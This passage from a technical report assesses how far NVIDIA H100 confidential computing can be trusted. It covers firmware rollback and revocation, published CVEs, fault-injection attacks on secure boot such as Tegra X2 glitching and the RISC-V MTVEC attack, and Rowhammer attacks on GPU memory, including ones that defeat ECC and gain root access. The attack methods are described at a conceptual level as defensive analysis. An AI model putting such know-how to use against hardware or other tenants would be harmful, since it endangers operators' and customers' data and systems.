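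NVIDIA has also raised the minimum VBIOS version for confidential computing. NVIDIA's 2023 blog post gave the minimum for the H100 as 96.00.5E.00.01. The August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list 96.00.D9.00, part of HGX Hopper 1.8.0, as the minimum for the H100 and H200. (The numbers are hexadecimal, so D9 comes after 5E.) The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had version 96.00.61.00.01, so some of their findings may not apply to a card with current firmware. The minimum stayed at 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

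Rollback protection can also cause problems for honest operators. The same release notes describe a fault in HGX Hopper 1.6.0 that could make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus when the server lost and regained power. NVIDIA fixed it in 1.7.0. Operators who find such a fault in a new release would normally return to the previous one until a fix arrived. If the GPU blocks older versions, they have to wait, so a manufacturer has reason to block only versions with serious flaws.

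### Manifests on hold

NVIDIA can also withdraw its approval of a firmware version without changing anything on the GPU. For each version, it publishes a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed list of the measurements a customer should expect. The manifest comes with its own certificates, and the customer's verification software can check with NVIDIA whether those certificates are still valid.

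The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a column for each manifest's status and mentions one status called CERTHOLD. NVIDIA leaves the definition to its verifier documentation, but the name closely resembles "certificateHold" in the general standard for certificates, which means a temporary suspension that the issuer can later lift or make a permanent revocation. Such a hold would let NVIDIA warn customers about a version while it investigates a problem.

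The GPU can still boot firmware whose manifest is on hold if the signature is valid and no rollback protection blocks it. The hold therefore works only if customers check the status and refuse to send secrets to a GPU that fails the check. If they ignore the warning or use an outdated local copy of the manifest, a hostile host can keep running the old firmware.

### Published firmware flaws

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23301, a flaw in the VBIOS of its Hopper and Blackwell server systems. An attacker could use a wrong setting in the VBIOS to select an unsafe level of debugging access. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists all Hopper versions up to and including 1.7.1 as affected. NVIDIA set its rollback limit at the same point, which suggests a connection, but it has not publicly linked the limit to the flaw.

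The flaw has a moderate official severity rating, even though it involves debugging access, which confidential computing is supposed to block. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives it a score of 4.2 out of 10, with no effect on confidentiality and low effects on integrity and availability. The main consequence NVIDIA describes is denial of service, which is outside the H100's threat model.

RedGem also lists Blackwell versions up to and including 1.2.0 as affected. NVIDIA's release notes from the previous month name version 1.2.0 for confidential computing on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, so anyone who had just followed them would have needed another update within weeks.

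Other recent records cover related products and components:

- GCVE's *CVE-2025-23302* (2025) describes a similar debugging flaw in LS10, the switch chip that connects the GPUs on a Hopper board. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.
- In Mondoo's *CVE-2024-0141*, the attacker is a tenant with access to a GPU on an eight-GPU Hopper board. By writing to an unsupported setting, the tenant could put the system into a bad state and cause a denial of service. This flaw has a score of 6.8.
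- A microcontroller in the B300, a later Blackwell product, had a flaw that could allow data tampering as well as denial of service, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA B300 MCU CX8 Exploit* (2026).
- The most serious of these flaws affects the DGX Spark desktop machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) gives a score of 8.2 to a memory error in its system firmware, which could let a privileged attacker run their own code and read data.

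None of these records names the FSP or GSP firmware of an H100. This is only weak evidence that the firmware is sound, because few people outside NVIDIA have been able to examine it closely.

Customers also have to keep the driver up to date, because it runs inside the CVM. In May 2026, OSG, a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers, warned of several flaws in NVIDIA's Linux drivers that could expose information or give an attacker more privileges (OSG, 2026). One of the affected branches, R580, is used in NVIDIA's August 2025 confidential-computing release. The host updates the firmware in the card's flash memory, and the customer can confirm the update only through attestation.

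## Fault injection and the defences against it

Signature checks and rollback protection work only if the chip carries out its instructions correctly. In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip at the right moment, which can make a correct program give a wrong result, such as accepting firmware with an invalid signature. The attacker needs physical access and often thousands of attempts, but not a firmware bug or NVIDIA's signing key. All the detailed public evidence of such attacks comes from chips other than the H100.

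### How a disturbance becomes a wrong result

Between two ticks of a processor's clock, signals pass through the circuits that compute the next value, and at the second tick the processor stores whatever has arrived. Designers choose a clock speed at which the slowest signal arrives in time, provided the voltage and temperature stay within their normal ranges. If a signal arrives late, the processor stores a wrong value and goes on to the next instruction.

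An attacker can cause such errors in several ways:

- Voltage glitching briefly lowers or raises the supply voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so some signals miss the tick.
- Clock glitching adds a tick too early. The attacker has to reach the clock signal, which large chips usually generate internally.
- Electromagnetic fault injection uses a small coil near the chip. A pulse in the coil induces currents in the wiring beneath it, so the attacker can aim at one area.
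- Laser fault injection shines light on the bare silicon, which releases electric charge and can flip a single stored bit. It is very precise, but the attacker has to open the package and use expensive equipment.

The immediate effects of fault injection are flipped bits in memory, corrupted instructions and skipped instructions, according to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of an NVIDIA chip. A talk abstract from NIST, the US standards agency, notes more generally that a hardware fault can change what a software instruction means. For example, if a flipped bit turns a jump into a harmless addition, the processor effectively skips the jump.

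Skipping a single instruction can defeat secure boot. A typical signature check ends with a conditional jump that sends the processor to an error routine if the signature is invalid. If the processor skips that jump, it continues to the next instruction, which starts the firmware even though the check correctly found the signature invalid.

Researchers understand these effects better than their causes. *CRAFT* (2025), which describes clock glitching on a RISC-V processor, criticises earlier work for focusing on skipped instructions and corrupted data without examining why a circuit fails. No model covers every possible fault, so a designer can protect against the known kinds and still miss an unknown one.

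### Why the boot ROM is the main target

An attacker who got past the signature check in the H100's boot ROM could run their own code before any other protection was in place. That code could then approve more of the attacker's firmware and record false measurements.

NVIDIA could not repair a weak boot ROM on GPUs it had already sold, because the ROM is part of the silicon. Some chips, such as NVIDIA's Tegra X2, can apply minor corrections to their boot ROM from fuses, but these corrections cannot add a missing voltage sensor or a second processor core.

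A bypass might also expose the keys used for attestation. Nertney explains that each H100 has a private identity key in its fuses and that NVIDIA destroys all other copies during manufacture. At each full reset, the GPU generates an attestation key and signs its certificate with the identity key. An attacker who extracted either key could sign a report that the GPU was running approved firmware in CC-On mode, even if it was not.

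The attacker could spend weeks extracting the key from their own H100 in a laboratory, then use it against customers elsewhere. Locked doors and cameras in the data centre would not prevent this. NVIDIA could revoke the GPU's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

A boot bypass on the H100 might not reveal either key. Chip designers can build a circuit that signs with a key but never releases it to firmware, and NVIDIA has not published how the H100 handles this. A bypass would not recover a model that was already in GPU memory, because the reset needed to reach the boot ROM erases that memory. The danger is to the next customer, who would receive a convincing attestation report from a GPU the attacker controls.

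### The Tegra X2 study

The Tegra X2, a 2016 NVIDIA chip that combines CPU cores with a small GPU, went into Tesla's Autopilot computers and the infotainment systems of some Mercedes cars. Researchers had already attacked its predecessor, the X1, which runs the Nintendo Switch games console. Some used voltage glitches to keep the X1's boot ROM readable, copied it, and found a software bug that let them run unsigned code. Others skipped the signature check directly.

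*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* examined whether the X2 was also vulnerable. The researchers used an off-the-shelf development module, a cheap programmable board to time the glitches, and a transistor that briefly shorted one of the module's power supplies. They first ran their own program on the boot processor to repeatedly add numbers and output the results. Glitching the supply made some of the output wrong, which showed that they could cause faults in that processor.

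They then studied the part of the boot ROM that the chip leaves readable and found a hidden bootloader that NVIDIA uses for factory testing. The boot ROM starts this program only if the fuses mark the chip as a pre-production part or one under failure analysis. The program accepts code over a serial connection and tests it with a simple checksum that anyone can calculate. The researchers therefore only had to disturb the decision about whether to start the factory bootloader, without having to defeat a signature check.

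Their automated search first succeeded after roughly eight hours, with two hits. After they narrowed the timing, they could open the bootloader within ten seconds, and usually within two. They argue that time to success is a better measure than success rate, since an attacker can make up for a low rate by trying more often. A few seconds is also short enough for a hidden device on the circuit board to repeat the glitch whenever the machine starts. Sellers of modified Nintendo Switch consoles had already used such implants.

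The researchers extracted the whole boot ROM and two encryption keys. They used these to work out the key for the next boot stage and decrypt that stage. In a normal boot, the X2 loads the two keys into its encryption hardware and then blocks further reads of them. The factory bootloader runs before that, so the keys were still readable.

The damage could have spread beyond one device. The study found evidence, partly from an NVIDIA patent, that the X2's boot ROM also holds up to 63 keys, one for each equipment maker, which the makers would use to send secrets safely through an untrusted factory. The H100's identity keys are different for every GPU, so extracting one would compromise only that GPU's identity, though an impostor may need only one genuine identity.

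NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the sensitive parts with tough epoxy or fixed metal shields, and building capacitors into the circuit board to smooth out glitches. The researchers replied that an attacker targeting a single chip could move it to a board without these protections.

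NVIDIA already knew about the usual software defences. The researchers found most of them in leaked boot ROM code for the X1+, a revised X1, but the X2 had none of them.

The X2's boot processor is an Arm core, and its boot ROM has no known code in common with Hopper's, so the study cannot show that an H100 is vulnerable. On the X2, the glitch changed the decision that depended on the fuses without changing the fuses themselves, so a report that included the fuse values, as the H100's does, would still have looked normal. It is worth checking whether the same could happen on an H100.

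### NVIDIA's attack on a RISC-V chip

NVIDIA's own security researchers found another way to exploit a glitch, which Matrosov and Zabrocki (2021) presented in *Glitching RISC-V chips* at the hacker conference DEF CON. NVIDIA had been replacing its Falcon processors with designs based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. When a RISC-V processor encounters an error, such as an instruction that does not exist, it jumps to an address stored in a register called MTVEC (machine trap vector). The code at that address is supposed to handle the error.

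The RISC-V manual did not define what this register should contain when the processor starts. Intruder's *CVE-2021-1104*, a copy of the vulnerability record that NVIDIA submitted, describes this as an ambiguity that could lead to leaked or altered data. Firmware normally puts a safe address in the register soon after starting. But if a glitch causes an error before then, the processor jumps to whatever address the register holds. An attacker who could place code there would gain control at the processor's highest privilege level.

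Moy (2021) reports in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* that the researchers tried this on a real NVIDIA chip. They had set out to attack firmware written in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program is free of certain errors. When they found no such error, they turned to the processor's specification. Moy works for AdaCore, which makes the SPARK tools, and presents this as a success for the language. The attack also shows that firmware with no known bugs can still be vulnerable.

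People disagreed about who was to blame. In a mailing-list post, *when the ISA is the weakest link*, Falvo (2021) blamed NVIDIA's "broken interpretation" of the specification, arguing that the register's starting value would do no harm if interrupts were off at reset, as the specification requires. But turning interrupts off only holds back signals from other devices. A RISC-V processor still jumps to the address in the register when it meets an invalid instruction, which is the sort of error a glitch can cause. A designer can avoid the whole problem by making the hardware set a safe address at reset.

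The record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, on the basis that an attacker could exploit it over a network without any privileges. But Matrosov and Zabrocki describe a physical attack, so the score probably overstates how easy the flaw is to exploit.

### What the common countermeasures can catch

Designers can try to detect a disturbance and shut the chip down, or add redundancy so that a single fault does not change the outcome. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* recommends doing both, because neither protects against every fault.

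The simplest defence is to repeat the check. The boot ROM verifies the firmware's signature, then tests the result again before starting the firmware. If a glitch makes the processor skip one jump, the second test still detects the error. An attacker can defeat this by glitching both tests or by corrupting a value that both read. The programmer also has to prevent the compiler from removing the second test, which it may treat as unnecessary.

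Programmers can also choose values that are unlikely to arise by accident. If 0 means "invalid" and 1 means "valid", flipping one bit changes the result. If the program instead uses 01011010 for "valid" and 10100101 for "invalid", all eight bits have to change, and the program can treat any other value as an attack. The stored result should start as "invalid" and change only at the end of a successful check, so that an interrupted check fails safely. These measures protect against flipped bits and cleared registers, but an attacker can still skip the instruction that acts on the result.

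A random delay before each check makes a glitch harder to time. If the check can fall at any of 100 equally likely moments, a glitch at a fixed time is one hundredth as likely to succeed as it would be without the delay. This works against an attacker who times the glitch from reset, but much less well against one who can time it from an event after the delay, recognised for example from the chip's power use. An attacker could also interfere with the random number generator so that the delay is always the same.

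Control-flow protection checks that a program follows an expected route. Hardware control-flow integrity normally checks the destinations of jumps, so it can catch a fault that sends the processor to the wrong place. It may miss a skipped conditional jump, because continuing to the next instruction is also a legal route. A counter can catch these skips if each step of the boot process adds to it and the program stops when the final total is wrong. Neither method catches a fault that changes the data without changing the route.

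In a lockstep design, two processor cores run the same program and a separate circuit compares their signals. Antmicro (2026) describes how this works in VeeR EL2, a RISC-V core, where the circuit raises an alarm if the signals differ. The second core, called the shadow core, has its own registers and receives the main core's inputs after a short delay. A disturbance that affects both cores at once therefore hits them at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

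Lockstep can catch skipped instructions and wrong calculations without any change to the software. But if a fault corrupts data before it reaches the cores, both cores will process the same wrong value and agree. An attacker could also target the comparison circuit or the setting that turns it off. VeeR EL2 offers some protection against this by treating an invalid code on its lockstep control signals as an error. PULP Platform, an open-processor research project, exposed a chip with three cores in lockstep to radiation. The chip detected and corrected all faults in the cores and memory, but the areas between protected regions, including the checkers, remained vulnerable. Unlike radiation, which strikes at random, an attacker would aim for those areas.

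Sensors can detect the disturbance itself. A voltage monitor can reset the chip when the supply moves outside its normal range, and a clock monitor can do the same when a clock edge arrives too early. NVIDIA has patented a design for chips with several power supplies, in which a circuit on one supply monitors another. An attacker may still find a glitch that is too short or too small to trigger a sensor but can cause a fault. Voltage and clock sensors may also miss electromagnetic pulses and lasers, which can affect a small area far from the sensor.

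The RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, combines several of these methods, including glitch detectors and a coprocessor for redundant checks. Raspberry Pi invited the public to attack it and published the outcome in *Security through transparency*. The conference talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* reports that the contest produced five different attacks on secure boot. In one, electromagnetic pulses hit a critical instruction twice without triggering the glitch detectors, which measure only at certain places on the chip. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proposes mitigations, and Raspberry Pi has since revised the chip.

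### How much a second check helps

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets past a check. On average, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts. If the firmware makes two checks and the attacker's chances against them are independent, the chance of passing both is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The table gives the average time to succeed. The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from tests of any chip.

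| Independent checks | Chance per attempt | At 1 attempt per second | At 100 attempts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 32 years | 116 days |

These are averages, so an attacker may succeed sooner. With two checks and one attempt per second, the chance of success within 12 days is about 63 percent. The time each attempt takes matters as much as its chance of success, so a chip that takes longer to restart is harder to attack. A random delay with 100 possible positions would raise the average time to defeat a single check from 17 minutes to about 28 hours, provided the attacker could not detect when the delay ended.

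The second check helps much less if the two checks' chances of failing are not independent. One long glitch might disturb both, especially if they run close together. Suppose that whenever the first check fails, the second also fails half the time. The chance of getting past both is then 1 in 2,000, and the average time to succeed is about 33 minutes instead of 12 days. If both checks read the same corrupted result, the second adds no protection.

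The chance of success per attempt also usually rises as the attacker learns more about the target. The Tegra X2 attack took hours at first, but only seconds once the researchers knew when to glitch. If an attacker can tell that a glitch has defeated the first check, perhaps from a change in power use, they can perfect that glitch before working on the next. Two glitches that each work half the time succeed together once in four attempts on average. Designers therefore try to use different kinds of checks, separate them by unpredictable intervals and avoid any outward sign of partial success. A chip can also limit the number of failed attempts, but then an ordinary fault might disable it permanently.

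### What NVIDIA has said about its own chips

NVIDIA says in its blog post that it added "fault injection countermeasures" during the Turing and Ampere generations. It does not name them, so they could be anything from a repeated check to a full set of sensors.

In August 2025, Adam Zabrocki, who had worked on the MTVEC attack, and his colleague Marko Mitic gave more details about the processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs in talks at the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON. According to the DEF CON talk, *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), each NVIDIA chipset now has between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores, and the company's total passed one billion in 2024. Recordings exist, but the slides do not seem to be public.

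Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a short summary of the Black Hat talk, lists "hardware glitch protections" among the features but does not explain how they work or which chips have them. The summary also misspells Mitic's name, so it is weak evidence for anything except that the subject came up.

Most of the other features protect against software attacks:

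- Pointer masking, in the usual RISC-V sense, makes the processor ignore the top bits of a memory address, so that software can store a label there. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) describes it as scrambling addresses, which seems to be a misunderstanding.
- Memory tagging gives each block of memory a label, so that the processor can detect a program using the wrong block.
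- Control-flow integrity stops an attacker from redirecting a program to code of their choice.
- A separation kernel divides one processor between several programs and keeps them apart.

RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, compares the separation kernel to a very basic hypervisor. Its partitions are independent, so engineers can verify each one separately. Their independence could also limit the damage from a successful glitch. If one partition handles driver messages and another signs attestation reports, an attacker who takes over the first does not automatically control the second. The separation would not help if the attacker took over the boot ROM or the kernel itself.

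NVIDIA wrote the separation kernel and the boot ROM in SPARK, according to Security Point Break. Programmers using SPARK state what each part of a program requires and guarantees, and the tools then try to prove that the code meets those conditions. Bristol, in *Proving Safety at Scale*, quotes Mitic as saying that this can rule out "whole classes of vulnerabilities". These include the kind of overflow that the FACEB13D group found in Booter on Ampere. Bristol, like Moy, works for AdaCore, but Mitic also points out that SPARK code can call code in other languages. The tools cannot prove what that code does, so programmers have to test it.

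The proofs also assume that the processor executes the program as written, and a glitch makes that assumption false. A proof that the boot ROM always rejects a bad signature does not cover the case where the processor skips the rejection. Moy lists robustness against cosmic rays among the properties that the SPARK tools do not check. Cosmic rays can flip bits much as an attacker does, though at random.

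The talks probably apply in part to Hopper, since its security processors are also RISC-V designs. But the public accounts do not identify which features were already in Hopper's silicon, and the H100 shipped well before the talks. Customers would need NVIDIA to confirm each feature for the exact chip they are renting.

### Open designs and the lack of H100 tests

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the role that the FSP plays in an H100. Its main processor uses lockstep. Academic researchers have analysed the lockstep core formally, proving mathematically how the circuit behaves under a defined set of faults. They showed that it withstands a single flipped bit. They also found a weakness in the register file, which holds the processor's working values, and contributed a fix.

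Such a proof covers only the faults in its model. A strong electromagnetic pulse can flip many bits at once, and the finished chip may have weaknesses that the design files do not show. Outsiders can see which faults the analysis covered and try others, but they cannot do this for the FSP because its circuit design is private and NVIDIA has not published which faults it should withstand. RISC-V International says NVIDIA has an internal team that tries to break its products. The MTVEC work shows that this team does serious research, but customers cannot see its results for Hopper.

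Neither NVIDIA nor independent researchers appear to have published a glitching test of an H100-class GPU. This could be because the GPU resists such attacks or because few people have tried them. An H100 is expensive to replace if a test damages it, and its high power consumption and separate power supplies make it harder to glitch than a small development board. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, which gives researchers less reason to report them.

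The closest public evidence is Kate's voltage glitching of the CMP 170HX, an Ampere mining card. Either its chip lacked NVIDIA's countermeasures, or they did not cover the part Kate attacked, or they were too weak. Hopper has a different boot process and may be better protected, but no one has published a test, so customers have to rely on NVIDIA's claim that it is.

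## Rowhammer faults in GPU memory

Glitching a chip's voltage requires physical access, but an attacker can cause Rowhammer faults just by running a program. The program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits change in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no permission to access. In 2025, researchers showed that this works on an NVIDIA graphics card, and by August 2026 they could use it to take over the computer containing the card, even with error correction on. They attacked workstation cards, which use a different kind of memory from the H100.

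### How reading one row changes another

The GDDR memory on graphics cards and the HBM in an H100 are both dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. This charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second.

DRAM consists of banks, each with thousands of rows. To read data, a bank has to activate the whole row that contains it. Each activation causes a little charge to leak from the rows beside it. Normally the next refresh restores the charge before a bit flips, but if a program activates a row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip.

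Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found in *GPUHammer* that the memory on their test card refreshed each row every 22 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 500,000 activations per bank between refreshes. They cite earlier laboratory tests that produced bit flips in DDR4, a common type of CPU memory, after about 10,000 activations of one row.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip looks for rows with many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate decoy rows to overwhelm it. The decoys leave fewer activations for each row. If 24 rows share 500,000 activations equally, each gets about 21,000.

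GPUs posed further problems. NVIDIA does not publish which addresses belong to which memory row, and a GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to fetch data from memory. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout from small timing differences and made up for the slow memory by running many threads in parallel.

### What error correction can miss

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can find and repair errors. A simple version stores four copies of each bit, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. When the hardware reads the copies back, it chooses the closer of the two patterns. The table shows what happens to a stored 0.

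| Flipped bits | Memory contains | Closest valid pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 | The hardware corrects the error |
| 2 | 0011 | Both equally close | The hardware detects the error but cannot correct it |
| 3 | 0111 | 1111 | The hardware "corrects" the 0 to a 1 |

The last case is silent data corruption. The hardware flips the one bit that was still right and reports a successful repair.

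Practical codes aim for the same three results with much less extra storage. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred that NVIDIA's workstation cards use 1 byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data. That is eight bits, but a code needs nine to correct every single-bit error in 16 bytes and also detect every double-bit error. Either the inferred layout is slightly wrong or some double-bit errors escape detection. NVIDIA has not published its code, so it is unclear which.

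### GPUHammer and model accuracy

GPUHammer tested an RTX A6000, an Ampere workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, hammering four banks produced eight bit flips in total.

In five image-recognition models, a single bit flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percent. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which some of the bits encode an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. The attack requires the attacker to share the GPU with the victim and steer the victim's data into a vulnerable row.

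The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in January 2025. In July, NVIDIA published a security notice citing their finding that ECC stops the attack, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC across its workstation and data-centre GPUs, including Hopper, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports. The advice was reasonable at the time because every flip the researchers had seen was a single-bit error. But on the A6000, ECC can reduce speed by up to 10 percent and uses 6.25 percent of memory, so some cloud providers leave it off.

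### The April 2026 attacks on page tables

Three more studies, made public in April 2026, targeted the GPU's page tables, which are stored in GPU memory and record which physical memory each program may use. A bit flip in the right place can give the attacker's program access to its own page table. The program can then edit the table to read or change anything in GPU memory.

Two of the studies, GeForge and *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues), went on to read and write the CPU's memory through the GPU. Both attacks required the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of system memory a device can access, to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in BIOS settings. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks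 can fully infiltrate your system*. The same article reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked even with the IOMMU on, again on an A6000 with ECC off. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's data in system memory. The attack corrupted that data, which the driver trusted, and so made the driver overwrite other parts of the operating system's memory. This gave the researchers root (full administrator) access to the computer.

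They also stole cryptographic keys and language-model weights from GPU memory. They reduced a model's accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero by changing a single branch in one of NVIDIA's math libraries. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

### GPUThor and the failure of ECC

Earlier attacks spread their activations roughly evenly between the decoys and the rows next to the victim, but GPUThor concentrates them on the rows next to the victim. This had been difficult because a GPU merges repeated reads of the same row into one activation. GPUThor avoids the merging and also uses the discovery that TRR acts much less often than expected. As a result, it can activate each attacking row up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

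The table gives their comparison of flip rates, all with ECC off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

More bit flips make an attack much faster. On the A6000, a takeover like GPUBreach's took about 22 hours with GPUHammer's method, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable flip, compared with 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's method.

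With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. The researchers enabled ECC only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore wrong to say that attacks on all four cards gained root access with ECC on.

In four banks of the A6000, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error. Three bits flipped in the silent error, and ECC flipped a fourth and recorded a correction. The program kept running, so the researchers could go on to gain root access as in GPUBreach, with the IOMMU on.

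The detected errors were also useful, because the A6000 lets programs keep running and using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after such an error before stopping them. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places. Taking over the computer this way needed less than a millisecond, but only worked with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable errors took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

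One silent error on one card is little evidence of how often this would work elsewhere. But the A5000 had more than three times as many flips per gigabyte, and with ECC off it produced two triple flips of the kind that causes silent errors.

Even without a takeover, the attacker can keep interrupting other users' work. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the A6000 until someone resets the card, and the researchers could cause about one an hour. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.

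The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a new notice in August. According to OSG (2026), NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. It says ECC alone is not a complete defence. Using ECC and the IOMMU together would have stopped the takeovers that relied on detected errors, but not the one that used the silent error.

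### What researchers have tested on HBM

HBM is also vulnerable to Rowhammer, at least in the laboratory. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) measured it in six HBM2 chips on boards with programmable hardware and found that bits flipped more easily in some chips than in others. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite a threshold of about 20,000 activations for HBM2. An attacker on a real GPU has less control because their reads go through the GPU's caches and memory controller.

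| Memory | Where tested | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Six chips on laboratory boards | Yes |
| HBM2 | NVIDIA A30, with GPUThor's method | None |
| HBM2e | NVIDIA A100, with GPUHammer's method | None |
| HBM3 | NVIDIA H100 | No published test found |

The A30 result is weak evidence that GPUs with HBM are safe. GPUThor was designed around the TRR in one type of GDDR6 memory and was tried on one gigabyte of the A30's memory. GPUThor also failed on several cards with GDDR6, which suggests that TRR varies even between cards with the same type of memory. The answer in the GPUHammer website's FAQ to whether GPUs like the H100 are affected is "Currently, no", which is best read as meaning that nobody has demonstrated an attack.

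HBM3 also has on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chip before the data reaches the GPU. An attacker would probably have to get past both it and the GPU's own ECC. On-die ECC makes small errors harder for an attacker to see, but several bit flips close together can still defeat it, as researchers have shown on DDR5.

The Next Web also raises the possibility of a takeover on the A100, but no one has reported a bit flip on that GPU. Lin and colleagues say that the A100's newer error handling would not stop an attack based on silent errors, since its ECC is no stronger. An attacker would still have to cause such errors first.

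### Who could hammer a GPU in CC mode

To hammer GPU memory, an attacker has to run their own code on the GPU. In CC mode, one CVM normally has the whole GPU to itself, and a hostile administrator cannot start programs there. This rules out the most obvious Rowhammer attack, in which one tenant hammers another tenant's data.

An earlier tenant could not leave corrupted data behind, because the GPU erases its memory at every reset. They could learn which memory rows are weak, since that depends on the chip, but to exploit them they would still need to run code during the next customer's session. They might also cause enough errors to put the card out of service.

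The more realistic danger is untrusted code that the customer runs. If the customer renting the H100 accepts only text prompts, its users have very little control over how the GPU reads memory, and there is no known way to hammer memory through prompts. But if the customer also lets users run their own GPU programs, or installs a tampered software package, the attacker has the access that GPUThor needs.

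If the attack worked on an H100, the attacker could read the model's weights and other users' prompts from GPU memory. Since the driver runs in the CVM, they might also gain root access there and, through it, the session keys. They would need a further attack to access the physical host.

Attestation would probably not reveal Rowhammer bit flips, just as it might not reveal an exploited firmware flaw. GSP-RM runs from GPU memory, so a flip could in principle alter this firmware after GSP-FMC has checked it, though no published attack has done so.

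### Whether encryption or integrity checks would help

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. If it did, with a typical AES memory-encryption mode, one flipped bit would scramble a whole 16-byte block on decryption. An attacker could then no longer change a single chosen bit of a page table, and most scrambled entries would be useless to them. They could still damage a model, since each flip would scramble eight 16-bit weights.

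Integrity checking would be a stronger defence. The GPU would store a tag with each piece of data, calculated with a secret key, and check it on every read. Unlike ECC, this would catch almost any number of flips. Lin and colleagues say that this could prevent their exploits, but it would take up memory and bandwidth. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data would use about 9 of the H100's 80 gigabytes.

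The check would also have to stop corrupted data before a program could use it. ECC detected the double errors on the A6000, but the 10-millisecond delay gave the attacker enough time to take over the computer.

Newer memory standards include ways to prevent the flips, such as counting how often each row is activated and refreshing its neighbours before the count gets dangerously high. NVIDIA cannot add these protections to the memory in existing GPUs with a driver update. A sudden rise in corrected errors can be a sign of an attack, although on the A6000 the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

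## Session keys and the encrypted path between CPU and GPU

A hostile host cannot run its own code on a GPU in CC mode, but it controls the memory and PCIe links through which the CVM and the GPU communicate. The driver in the CVM and the GPU therefore agree on secret keys at startup and use them to encrypt or sign most of what they exchange. The GPU stores the decrypted data in the compute protected region (CPR), behind hardware firewalls.

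### Agreeing on a secret in view of the host

The driver and the GPU set up their keys with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for hardware components to authenticate each other and open encrypted sessions. The industry group DMTF publishes the standard, and its *SPDM Specification* (2025) is the latest release of this version. Gu and colleagues found from the driver's code that the driver starts the session as the requester and the GSP answers as the responder.

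At this point the two sides have no shared key, so the host can read their first messages. They get around this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both arrive at the same result. Here is an example with tiny numbers, in which everyone knows the starting values 3 and 17:

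1. The driver picks 10. It raises 3 to the power of 10, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 8.
2. The GSP picks 7. It raises 3 to the power of 7, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 11.
3. The driver raises 11 to the power of 10 and divides by 17. The remainder is 15.
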